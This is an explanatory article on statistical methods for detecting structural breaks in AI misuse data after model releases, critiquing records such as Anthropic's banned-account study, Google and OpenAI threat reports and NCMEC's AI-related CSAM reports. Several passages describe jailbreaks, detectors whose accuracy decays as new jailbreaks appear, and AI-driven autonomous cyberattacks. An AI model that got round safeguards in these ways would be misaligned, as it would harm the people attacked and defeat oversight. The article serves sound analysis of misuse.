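# Detecting structural breaks in AI misuse after model releases

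## What is a structural break in misuse data, and why might a model release cause one?

A structural break in misuse data is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Companies, police forces and researchers record how often people use AI to write phishing emails, clone voices, make fake nude images from photographs of strangers or break into computers, usually as a weekly or monthly count. Suppose an abuse desk receives an average of 20 reports a week in the six months before a new AI model is released, and 30 a week in the six months after. If the increase reflects a lasting change in the underlying process, the data contain a structural break, and the date of the change is called the changepoint.

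One busy week would not be enough to show a structural break. When reports arrive independently, weekly counts vary around their average by roughly its square root. For an average of 20, that is about 4.5, so a week with 30 or more reports happens about once a year by chance. Twenty-six weeks that average 30 are very unlikely to be chance, but they show only that the process producing the reports changed. The model may not have caused the change, and harm may not have increased.

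### Five shapes of change

The simplest structural break is a jump in the average. The table compares it with four other patterns, using invented weekly counts from before and after a release.

| Shape | What changes | Four weeks before | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | The average | 19, 21, 20, 20 | 30, 29, 31, 30 |
| Change of slope | The growth per week | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 22, 24, 26 |
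| Change of variance | The scatter around the average | 19, 21, 20, 20 | 8, 33, 12, 27 |
| Change of mix | The shares of different abuses | 15 phishing, 5 malware each week | 5 phishing, 15 malware each week |
| Temporary spike | The average, for a short time | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 90, 45, 20, 20 |

Most of this fits into one equation:

y_t = a + b·t + δ·D_t + γ·(t − τ)·D_t + e_t

Here y_t is the count in week t, τ is the changepoint, and D_t is 0 before τ and 1 from τ onwards. If the level jumps, δ is nonzero, and if the slope changes, γ is nonzero. A change of variance alters the spread of the error e_t. In a spike, D_t returns to 0 after a few weeks, so a spike is not a structural break by the definition above, although it can easily be mistaken for one while it lasts. A change of mix may not appear in the equation, because the total can stay at 20.

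A change of slope is hard to notice early. In the table, a forecaster who keeps expecting 20 is wrong by 0, 2, 4 and then 6. *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, by Castle, Doornik and Hendry, uses such a run of growing errors in one direction to detect that a trend has shifted.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) shows a real change of mix on Dread, a dark-web discussion forum. The study searched 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud communities for 32 AI-related expressions. Mentions rose from 1.4 a month in the 58 months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 29.1 a month in the 35 months after it. The hacking community's share of mentions rose from 17% to 66%, while the share from communities devoted to fraud techniques fell from 70% to 22%, although their own count rose. These figures measure discussion, not crime, and the choice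 of search terms guarantees part of the increase, because the most frequent term is "ChatGPT", which nobody could have mentioned before the product existed.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, provides an example of a spike in misuse. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images on the social network X in the nine days before 31 December 2025, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date. The number fell after X limited image creation to paying users. These totals include harmless pictures; the two available estimates of the sexualised share are at least 41% and about 65%. The fall in posts may also overstate the fall in misuse, because the limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexualised images out of public view.

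### What goes into a count

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the yearly harm from a type of cyberattack into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. A misuse record rarely measures damage, and it contains only what somebody noticed and passed on. For a count of successful AI-assisted abuses, a suitable version is:

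count = actors × share using AI × attempts per actor × success rate × share detected × share reported

In another example with invented numbers, 10% of 1,000 actors use AI, each of them makes 4 attempts a week, and 25% of attempts succeed, which makes 100 successful abuses a week. If 40% of these are detected and half of the detected ones are reported, the desk gets its 20 reports.

Multiplying any one of the six factors by 1.5 raises the count to 30. If there are 1,500 actors, or each makes six attempts, or 37.5% of attempts succeed, the number of abuses rises from 100 to 150 and more people get hurt. If detection improves from 40% to 60%, or reporting from 50% to 75%, the desk also receives 30 reports, but the number of abuses is still 100. A release could plausibly increase detection or reporting too. Press coverage may prompt victims to describe a scam as AI-made, and platforms may install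 new detectors because they expect trouble.

If a larger share of offenders use AI, AI-assisted abuse can rise without any increase in total abuse. Suppose 1,000 offenders commit an average of one abuse each per week, with or without AI, and 100 of them use it. If 50 more switch to AI, the AI-assisted count rises from 100 to 150 a week, while the total stays at 1,000. A series that counts only AI-assisted cases cannot distinguish this substitution from new crime.

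Changes in these factors can also cancel out. If the success rate doubles to 50% while detection halves to 20%, the desk still receives 20 reports, even though there are now 200 abuses. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) suggests why detection might fall. Defenders catch mass phishing and fraudulent websites largely by their repeated patterns, and generated text varies more from one message to the next.

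Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the change in the log of the count is the sum of the changes in the logs of the six factors. A single series gives only one equation for these six unknowns, so we cannot tell from the count alone which factor changed, even if we are certain that a break occurred.

Uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than without it, can be divided similarly. Murray and colleagues distinguish volume uplift (more attacks), efficacy uplift (a higher chance of success) and target uplift (larger or better-defended victims). Target uplift could increase the damage per case without changing the number of cases. Across their nine attack scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. The figures come from the judgement of experts and of language models playing the role of experts, and Murray and colleagues call them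 illustrative.

### Why a release can change a great deal, or nothing

Many abuses consist of steps that must all succeed. The chance of the whole is then a product as well:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing a step, given the steps before it. Products of this kind behave almost like thresholds. With ten steps and a 70% chance at each, the whole attempt succeeds less than 3% of the time; at 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time. An improvement of less than a third per step has multiplied the result by twelve. And if a single step has a chance of zero, so does the whole, until a model comes along that can sometimes do that step.

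A steady gain in skill can abruptly change what is feasible, at least in a laboratory. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, designed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. According to The Decoder, the next best model averaged 16. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic counted two working exploits from an earlier model in several hundred attempts and 181 from Mythos Preview.

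Whether the change carries over into misuse depends on which stages of an attack were difficult. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, call a stage that poses significant hurdles for the attacker a bottleneck. They argue that AI matters most where it reduces the time, money or expertise needed for a stage that used to demand a lot of it, such as finding an unknown vulnerability, which can take an expert months. Making an easy stage easier achieves little. Speeding up one stage also doesn't help if the next cannot keep pace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group's money launderers can process 50 stolen accounts a week. A model that lets the group steal 120 accounts a week instead of 60 would not increase the number of frauds it completes.

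Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from underground forums and chat channels. They found that low-skilled offenders got little out of AI coding tools, because ready-made scripts already did the job, and the obstacles to growth were administration, customer management and cashing out. The exceptions were trades that already relied on automation, including social media bots, manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

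This is good evidence that a release need not cause a break, but weaker evidence about the newest models. The data stop at the end of 2025, and the study leaves out state hackers and serious organised crime groups, which have the resources to use a more capable model well. If misuse succeeds only once models pass some threshold of capability, we can't infer much about models above it from years of small effects below it.

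### Release date and access date

The release date is the day a company announces or launches a model. The access date is the day a group of misusers can first use that model or an equally capable one, and it differs between groups. A fraudster with a credit card may have access within an hour of the launch. A fraudster who depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, has to wait until one of those is as capable as the new model.

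The gap between a model's announcement and its general release can be long. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), so the announcement did not give ordinary criminals access to the model. An analyst who looks for a jump in misuse in the week of such an announcement is testing the effect of the news rather than the effect of access.

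Knowing when people gained access to a feature does not settle the timing of a break either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, linked the surge in Grok images to the launch of an image-editing feature, SpaceDaily reported. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. The feature made the abuse possible, and Musk's post publicized it to millions of people. A daily count cannot easily separate their effects.

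At the other extreme, Sundriyal and colleagues found no mention of AI in Dread's banking community until 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and none in its money-laundering community until 27 months after. Those dates rest on only three and five mentions, respectively, but they are consistent with a tool reaching different parts of a criminal trade at different times.

### Lagging and anticipating forecasts

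A lagging forecast of misuse changes only after the misuse data change, while an anticipating forecast changes beforehand, based on other information such as a release calendar or an uplift trial. An uplift trial compares what people can do with and without a model.

The difference matters because of a point that the Oxford economist David Hendry has pressed for decades. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, define forecast failure as a significant deterioration in performance against what the forecaster had reason to expect, and they name structural breaks as the main culprit. A wrong model, they argue, does surprisingly little damage by itself. In a simple version of their equation,

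y_t = θ + β·(z_{t−1} − κ) + e_t

θ is the long-run average of the count, z is some useful predictor (say, traffic on a fraud forum) and κ is the average of z. A forecaster who has never heard of z still forecasts correctly on average, because the missing term averages zero. The same holds if β changes while θ stays put: the errors grow, but they balance out. Now let θ move from 20 to 30. A forecaster who knew the old equation perfectly is too low by 10 on average, week after week, until she revises θ.

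How quickly she recovers depends on her method. If she averages the last ten weeks, she will forecast 21 after one week at the new level, 25 after five and 30 only after ten. A persistence forecast assumes that the recent level or trend will continue. The simplest version repeats last week's count, so it catches up after one week. But it also repeats last week's noise, which doubles the variance of its errors, compared with forecasting the true average, when the level is stable. Castle and colleagues liken such methods to insurance. They add that real shifts are seldom neat steps, so catching up may take longer than in this example.

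A forecaster who tries to anticipate breaks might, on release day, give even odds to a lasting rise from 20 to 30. She would then forecast 25 before any new report came in. Her forecast will be off by about 5 whether or not the rise happens, while a forecast of 20 would be off by about 0 or 10. Forecasting 25 is an improvement only if her odds are roughly right.

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for forecasting a break before it happens. The break must be predictable, information relevant to predicting it must exist, and the forecaster must have that information in time. The forecasting model must use the information, there must be a workable way to choose that model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. They also separate the regular forces that drive a series from the outside events that shift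 it, such as new laws, wars and new technology. A model release is an outside event with a public date, but the size of its effect and the delay before it appears are not known in advance.

Castle and colleagues concede that they have no clear-cut example from economics of a break forecast in advance. They also note that such forecasts are hard to judge because people react to them. If a warning leads a company to tighten its safeguards in time, the predicted rise in misuse doesn't happen, and the forecast looks wrong.

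## What do the available records of misuse count?

To test for a break or score a forecast of one, an analyst needs a series that counts the same thing in the same way before and after a release. Records of AI misuse seldom meet that standard. Companies and hotlines keep them to catch offenders, warn customers or pass tips to the police, and they change their methods whenever they find better ones. The table compares five kinds of record.

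| Record | Who reports | How often, and how late | What can raise the count without more misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned by AI companies | The company that bans them | Occasional studies, months after the bans | Better detectors, more investigators |
| Companies' threat reports | Security teams at AI and software companies | Every few months, on cases that may be months old | More tips, more interest in AI, a looser definition |
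| Public abuse reports | Victims, website owners, volunteers | Continuously, once somebody notices the abuse | Publicity, an easier form, a few very active reporters |
| Incident databases | Editors or software that collect news stories | As stories appear, sometimes long after the event | More press coverage |
| Reports of AI-generated child abuse material | Online companies and the public | Continuously, but with totals published mostly once a year | A new law, a new scanning system, an ambiguous form |

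### Accounts banned by Anthropic

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were neither all the banned accounts nor a random sample of them. An account could be included only if automated safeguards or investigators noticed it, Anthropic banned it, and the investigators knew enough about the user's activity to classify it.

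Anthropic summarised what each user had done and matched the behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue lists tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals, such as phishing. The 832 accounts yielded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Most users sought help with preparation, with 69% using Claude to develop tools, chiefly malware. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

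Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added these parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim. The total therefore ranks cases by how worrying they are and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It draws partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, which flag harmful requests, so a change to the classifiers could alter both which accounts enter the record and how risky they appear.

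Between the first and second half-years, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16, but the kind of help people asked for changed. Account discovery (listing the user accounts on a compromised system) became 8.9% more common and automated theft of data 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes suggest that more users were already working inside somebody else's network.

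Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 22.6 percentage points. If about half the accounts fell in each half-year, random variation would produce a gap of more than 7 points only about one time in twenty. Better detection is harder to rule out, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed. They point to the growth in requests for help inside networks as a sign of real change, but better detection of such requests would produce the same growth.

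Anthropic recorded about 0.50 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half-year, and about 1.28 in the second. If the true mix of users never changed and better detection explains the whole rise, the chance of a riskier account entering the record must have grown about 2.5 times as much as the chance of a low-risk one. That would be a big improvement in six months, though a smaller one could explain part of the rise. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, which counts against another explanation, that investigators wrote fuller summaries and so noticed more dangerous behaviour. Fuller summaries should have contained more techniques.

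Even if the whole increase was real, nobody could tie it to a particular model using only two averages. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October, Opus 4.5 in November, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. The table below gives five invented histories of the medium-or-higher share that all produce the published 33.5% and 56.1%, assuming equal numbers of accounts each month.

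| Invented history | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump after month 3 | 10.9% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Jump after month 6 | 33.5% | 33.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Jump after month 9 | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Steady rise | 27.8% | 39.2% | 50.4% | 61.8% |
| Temporary spike | 33.5% | 33.5% | 78.7% | 33.5% |

The changepoint could fall in spring, autumn or winter, and the last two rows have no lasting jump in level. Monthly figures would rule out most of these histories. Knowing which model and product each account used would also help. Four in five of the users misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an improvement to that product might have mattered as much as a new model.

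A more serious problem is that the techniques in the catalogue may not capture what has changed. The highest-scoring user, at 100, was the group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and some low-risk ones. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack by itself, and ATT&CK had no category for that. Technique counts could therefore stay flat during the change that analysts most want to detect.

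### Detectors that age

The catch rate of an unchanged detector can shift because the people it is meant to catch change their methods. Piet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using ten months of dated conversations between language models and real users, some of whom had tried jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Detectors trained once, on early examples, got worse as new jailbreaks appeared. Retraining a detector every week on its own past labels reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless messages.

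Catching 99.7% of jailbreaks instead of 96% raises a misuse count by only about 4%. The error can be much larger when a detector starts out poor, since going from catching 20% to 40% doubles the count. Anthropic cannot know exactly what share of cyber abuse it catches, because its records don't include the cases it misses.

False alarms can cause a larger distortion, particularly after a release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company handles a million harmless messages and 500 jailbreaks a week. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate and a 96% catch rate, its detector flags 1,000 harmless messages and 480 jailbreaks, for a total of 1,480. Then a popular new model doubles the harmless traffic. The detector now flags 2,480 messages, an increase of 68%, although the number of jailbreaks has not changed. Human review should remove most of these errors before accounts are banned, so false alarms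 distort counts of raw flags more than counts of banned accounts.

Companies could correct for upgrades by running the old detector alongside the new one for a while. If the old version finds 60 cases in a month and the new one finds 90 in the same traffic, the analyst can divide later counts by 1.5 to compare them with earlier ones. This correction works only while the ratio stays the same, and the results of Piet and colleagues suggest it will drift as the old detector ages. It would still be better than joining the two series unadjusted. Anthropic has already updated its classifiers in response to the 832-account study and now blocks some prohibited requests immediately, so a third half-year of data would not be directly comparable with the first two.

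### Threat reports and their turning points

The number of cases in threat reports depends on how many leads a company has and which ones it chooses to write up. OpenAI began publishing such reports in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That is about two a month, or six a quarter. If the underlying rate stayed constant, about 15% of quarters would still have nine or more by chance, so a 50% rise in the rate could easily go unnoticed.

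Companies also report cases late. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026), OpenAI described a Cambodian scam network it had disrupted "earlier this year" after a tip from WhatsApp. Without the tip, the case might have appeared later or never. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) explained that offenders may use different companies' models at different points in their work, so a single company's reports can miss part of an operation. If offenders move to a competitor's model, the first company's count falls even if total misuse stays the same.

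Google's Threat Intelligence Group draws on a wider range of evidence, including its own research, misuse of Google's Gemini models, and break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant unit. Its reports have repeatedly announced turning points. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) declared "a new operational phase of AI abuse", in which malware consulted a language model while running. It based this on five malware families, three seen in real operations and two still experimental. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that offenders were using its models to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities. Both reports could be right, because the two companies had different evidence.

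The next edition, in February 2026, was more cautious: Google had not yet seen state hackers or propaganda operations achieve breakthroughs that fundamentally altered the threat. By May, Google described a transition to "industrial-scale" use and the first zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) Google inferred the use of AI partly from the code's textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and invented severity score. This method will find fewer cases once criminals learn to delete the comments.

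In its September report, which focused on autonomy, Google wrote that hackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*. CyberInsider noted that Google had still not seen anyone run a fully autonomous system that found and exploited zero-days in real targets. Ten weeks later, Google declared in the title of its November 2026 edition that agentic activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold". In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reported that Google had found a system that compared software before and after a patch, worked out which flaw the patch fixed, then wrote and launched an attack without human help.

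A first sighting is weak evidence of when something changed, though these announcements may well describe real changes. Suppose that 1% of break-ins were fully automated in each of two successive quarters, and that Google examined 100 break-ins per quarter. It would have a 37% chance of seeing no fully automated break-ins in the first quarter and a 63% chance of seeing at least one in the second. Google would report a "first" in the second quarter 23% of the time, even though nothing had changed. Its investigators will also find a first case sooner if they examine more break-ins or look harder for AI.

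The definition of the threshold is also unclear. In Otto's account, no human is involved at any stage of the intrusion. Mancini (2026), in The Hill story *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, wrote that Google had placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Perhaps the operator only starts the system, but someone counting such attacks would need to know whether that is the case.

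To make the claim testable, Google could publish the number of break-ins it investigated each month and the number that met a fixed, written definition of a fully automated attack. It would need to date each case by when the break-in happened, because dating by the report would put three months of attacks on one day. Its investigators would also have to recheck older cases against the same definition, since nobody was looking for automated attacks as carefully in 2024. With a year of these figures before the supposed threshold and several months after it, an analyst could test whether the fully automated share of break-ins had jumped, risen steadily or briefly spiked.

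Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If zero-days appeared independently at a steady rate of 11 per month, about one month in 400 would have 22 or more. But they are not independent, because one group may use several in a single campaign. The count also includes zero-days that people found without AI, and one high month is not enough to show whether the increase is lasting or temporary.

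Counting only attacks that involve AI will become less useful. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, told ITPro in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers probably now use it "in some capacity". If so, the share of attackers using AI can't rise much further, and a count of AI-assisted attacks becomes a count of all attacks. Any later break would have to appear in how attackers use AI or how much damage they do.

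### Incident databases and public reports

Incident databases create entries from news reports, so their dates and totals reflect news coverage. On 8 September 2026, the day Google published its autonomy report, the OECD's incident monitor gained an entry titled *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026). Its AI-generated summary covers attacks observed around the world in 2025 and 2026. A count of entries by date would show one incident in September, although there were many attacks spread over more than a year. If Google had released its findings in two parts, the same attacks might have produced two entries.

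Public reporting sites, such as AbuseIPDB for malicious internet addresses and Chainabuse for cryptocurrency scams, receive reports every day and have more cases. Victims usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI, so these sites measure total abuse. This avoids mistaking a switch to AI for new crime, but a release's effect is visible only if it changes the total noticeably. Lists of exploited software flaws have the same limitation.

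### When one company made the jump

The clearest example of a jump that came from reporting is in the data on child sexual abuse material. US law requires companies to report such material, when they become aware of it, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. In January 2023, NCMEC began tracking reports related to generative AI. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, it received 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The yearly counts seem to show a break between 2024 and 2025, when reports rose 22-fold.

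About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI division, which had been scanning data intended for training its models. Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, and that all 380,000 were matches between the training data and a database of known abuse images. None concerned an AI-generated image. Amazon had set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, so many of the matches were not abuse material.

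NCMEC's form had a single box labelled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for a new AI-generated image, a text prompt asking for one, or an old photograph in a training set. Amazon's reports contained too little detail to tell these apart, but for six months newspapers and the press release for a Senate bill presented the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying it warned NCMEC, when setting up the reporting channel in 2024, that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable.

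Reports increased even when Amazon's are excluded. NCMEC's categories for the remaining 2025 reports add up to at least 330,000, about five times the 2024 total for all companies together. About 7,000 reports concern users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, 30,000 concern attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt, and 145,000 concern users who used AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file. In another 133,000, NCMEC could not tell how AI was involved. Without the same breakdown for 2024, we cannot say which of these categories grew. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that companies report very little AI-generated material, whereas NCMEC later cited the 182,000 reports in the first three categories as a sign of AI's growing role. They disagree largely about which of those categories should count as AI-generated abuse.

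A new rule or a single company can also easily shift other totals in NCMEC's data. Reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in 2025 and reports of online enticement rose 158%, after a 2024 law made companies report both. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes the growth partly to that law. Just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025, and five filed more than 75% of the total. Amazon changed its reporting again in early 2026, and NCMEC says the reports have become more useful. If Amazon is also filing fewer reports, the 2026 total could fall sharply without any fall in abuse.

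The measured increase also depends on what is counted. *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, found 8,029 realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, an increase of 14%. Reports received rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,443, according to *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026). If the 8,029 includes those videos, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, even though the total rose.

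## How is a past break tested for and dated?

Even when a series counts the same thing throughout, an analyst still has to decide whether it changed and when. This is easiest when the date comes from outside the data, such as the day a group of misusers gained access to a model. Here are twelve weeks of invented counts, with access beginning at the end of week 6:

17, 24, 20, 15, 22, 22 | 31, 26, 27, 38, 33, 37

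The average is 20 a week before access and 32 a week after it.

### The Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for this situation in 1960. It compares one regression for the whole series with two separate regressions, one for each side of a date fixed in advance. In the simplest version, each regression is just an average. If we predict every week with the overall average of 26, the squared errors add up to 614. If we predict 20 for the first six weeks and 32 for the last six, they add up to 182. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

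F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors with one regression and with two, k is the number of coefficients in each regression, and n is the number of weeks. Here F = 432 ÷ 18.2 = 23.7. If the average had never changed and the errors were independent, F would exceed 4.96 only one time in twenty.

This rules out a constant average but does not establish a jump. A single straight line that rises by 1.8 a week through all twelve weeks fits better than the two averages, with squared errors of 163. When we repeat the test with a separate straight line on each side of the date, the squared errors fall only to 124. This gives an F of 1.2, far below the new threshold of 4.46. The counts clearly rose, but twelve weeks are too few to tell whether they jumped when access began or had been growing all along.

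The test also assumes that the noise is equally large before and after the date. Counts usually violate this assumption because they vary more when their average is higher. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends the related Wald test, which can allow for unequal noise.

### Jumps and slopes in one equation

An interrupted time series regression fits both straight lines at once. It is the equation for a structural break with the changepoint fixed in advance:

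Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·time since + error

"After" switches from 0 to 1 at the chosen date, and "time since" counts the weeks from that date, starting at 0. The table shows the estimates for the invented series.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | The starting level | 18.6 |
| b1 | Growth per week before the date | 0.4 |
| b2 | The jump, measured from where the old trend would have been | 6.2 |
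| b3 | The change in weekly growth after the date | 1.4 |

By week 12 the old trend would have reached 23.4, and the fitted line is at 36.4. The difference of 13 is the estimated effect in that week, assuming the old trend would have continued. The 95% interval for the jump is about −5 to 17, so the data are compatible with no jump.

The coding of "time since" is easy to get wrong. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) originally multiplied b3 by the time since the start of the study. *Corrigendum to: Interrupted time series regression* (2020) changed this to the time since the intervention. Both versions fit the same lines, but in the original, b2 is the gap between the lines at week 0, well before the intervention. For our series, b2 would then be −3.4, which a reader could mistake for a fall.

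The analyst should choose the expected shape of the break before looking at the data: a jump, a change of slope, both, a delayed change or a temporary one. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that picking whichever shape fits best raises the risk of mistaking random variation for an effect. For a model release, the choice depends on how misusers get access to the model and learn to use it. A jump is plausible if a fraud group already has a working scheme and can use the model on launch day. A gradual change of slope is more likely if people have to learn the tool from each other. When a company gives access to a few customers first and to everyone months later, the analyst can treat the period in between separately.

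### Three sources of false breaks

Counts from nearby weeks tend to be similar, which statisticians call autocorrelation, because a scam campaign that starts in one week often continues into the next. As a result, 26 weekly counts contain less information than 26 independent ones, and a test that assumes independence understates the uncertainty. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.5 and fades steadily with distance, the true standard error of a long-run average is about 1.7 times the calculated one. A test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would then give them about 26% of the time.

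After fitting the regression, analysts check the remaining errors for autocorrelation. If they find it, they can widen the standard errors with a method such as Newey–West, or model the dependence directly. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures*, a study of chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, found strong autocorrelation in monthly case rates and used the Newey–West method. Even with these corrections, tests can find too many breaks when the errors are strongly correlated, as Casini and Perron (2018) note in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*.

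Seasonal patterns can also produce a false break. ChatGPT came out just before the holidays. If online shopping scams rise every December, a comparison of autumn with winter will show an increase even if the model had no effect. Researchers can correct for this by adding a term for each calendar month, or a smooth yearly wave, to the regression. This requires data from earlier Decembers, so a series that begins six months before ChatGPT's release is too short.

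The third problem is overdispersion, which means that counts vary more than they would if reports were independent. Suppose an abuse desk gets an average of 20 reports a week, from an average of five campaigns that produce four reports each. If campaigns arrive independently, the variance of the weekly count is 80 instead of 20, and the true standard error is twice what a standard Poisson regression gives. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would then detect a break about a third of the time when nothing had changed. Analysts usually estimate the extra variance from the data and scale up the standard errors. Counting campaigns instead of reports would be better, if the records allow it.

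These corrections may make little difference when the effect is large and the series is long. Lopez Bernal and colleagues used 59 months of Italian hospital data to estimate how the country's 2005 smoking ban affected admissions for acute heart problems. Their basic model gave a fall of 11%. Adjusting for season and overdispersion left the estimate about the same, and the evidence for it was still strong. There were several hundred such admissions each month. Few misuse records have that many cases a month or stay comparable for five years.

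### When the date is unknown

If nobody knows when a change might have happened, an analyst can run the Chow test at every possible date and keep the date with the largest F. That date also leaves the smallest sum of squared errors, so a single search both tests for a break and dates it. But even when there is no break, the largest of many F values tends to be higher than the F from a single test, so the usual threshold is too low.

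In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out thresholds for tests that search for the break date. As Hansen explains, analysts normally exclude the first and last 15% of dates, where one side of the break would have too few observations. For a single coefficient in a long series, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 6.63 if the date is fixed in advance and 12.16 if the analyst searches for it. Someone who searched but used the lower threshold would find a break in about 13% of stable series. An analyst who sees a rise in March on a chart and then tests March also needs the higher threshold, because they have already searched every month by eye.

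Even the stricter thresholds assume a long series. Hansen tested for a break in an equation forecasting US economic growth, which had seven coefficients and used quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Under Andrews's thresholds, a result as large as the one he found had a 0.8% probability of arising without a break. Hansen then simulated many series with no break, searched each in the same way, and found a result at least as large in 10.6% of them, which left little evidence of a break. An analyst with only 52 weekly counts should run this kind of simulation before trusting the published thresholds.

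Leaving out the last 15% of dates also makes the search poor at finding recent breaks. With two years of weekly data, it excludes the last 16 weeks, which may be the entire period since the latest release. Methods that run as data arrive are better suited to those weeks.

### More than one break

The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method finds the set of dates that gives the smallest total squared error. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund, 2021) describes how to choose the number of breaks. The analyst first tests for one break against none. If she finds one, she splits the series at the estimated date and tests each part for another break, with thresholds that allow for the search. She repeats this until she finds no more breaks.

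The step-by-step procedure can stop too soon. A single break fits a temporary spike badly, because the average after any one date mixes high and normal weeks, so the first test may find nothing. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with a test of no breaks against any number up to a limit (five is enough for most purposes), and using the step-by-step procedure only if that test finds evidence of a break.

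Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley took a different approach to the number of breaks in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). Their algorithm, PELT, minimises

total = sum of the segments' costs + β × number of changepoints

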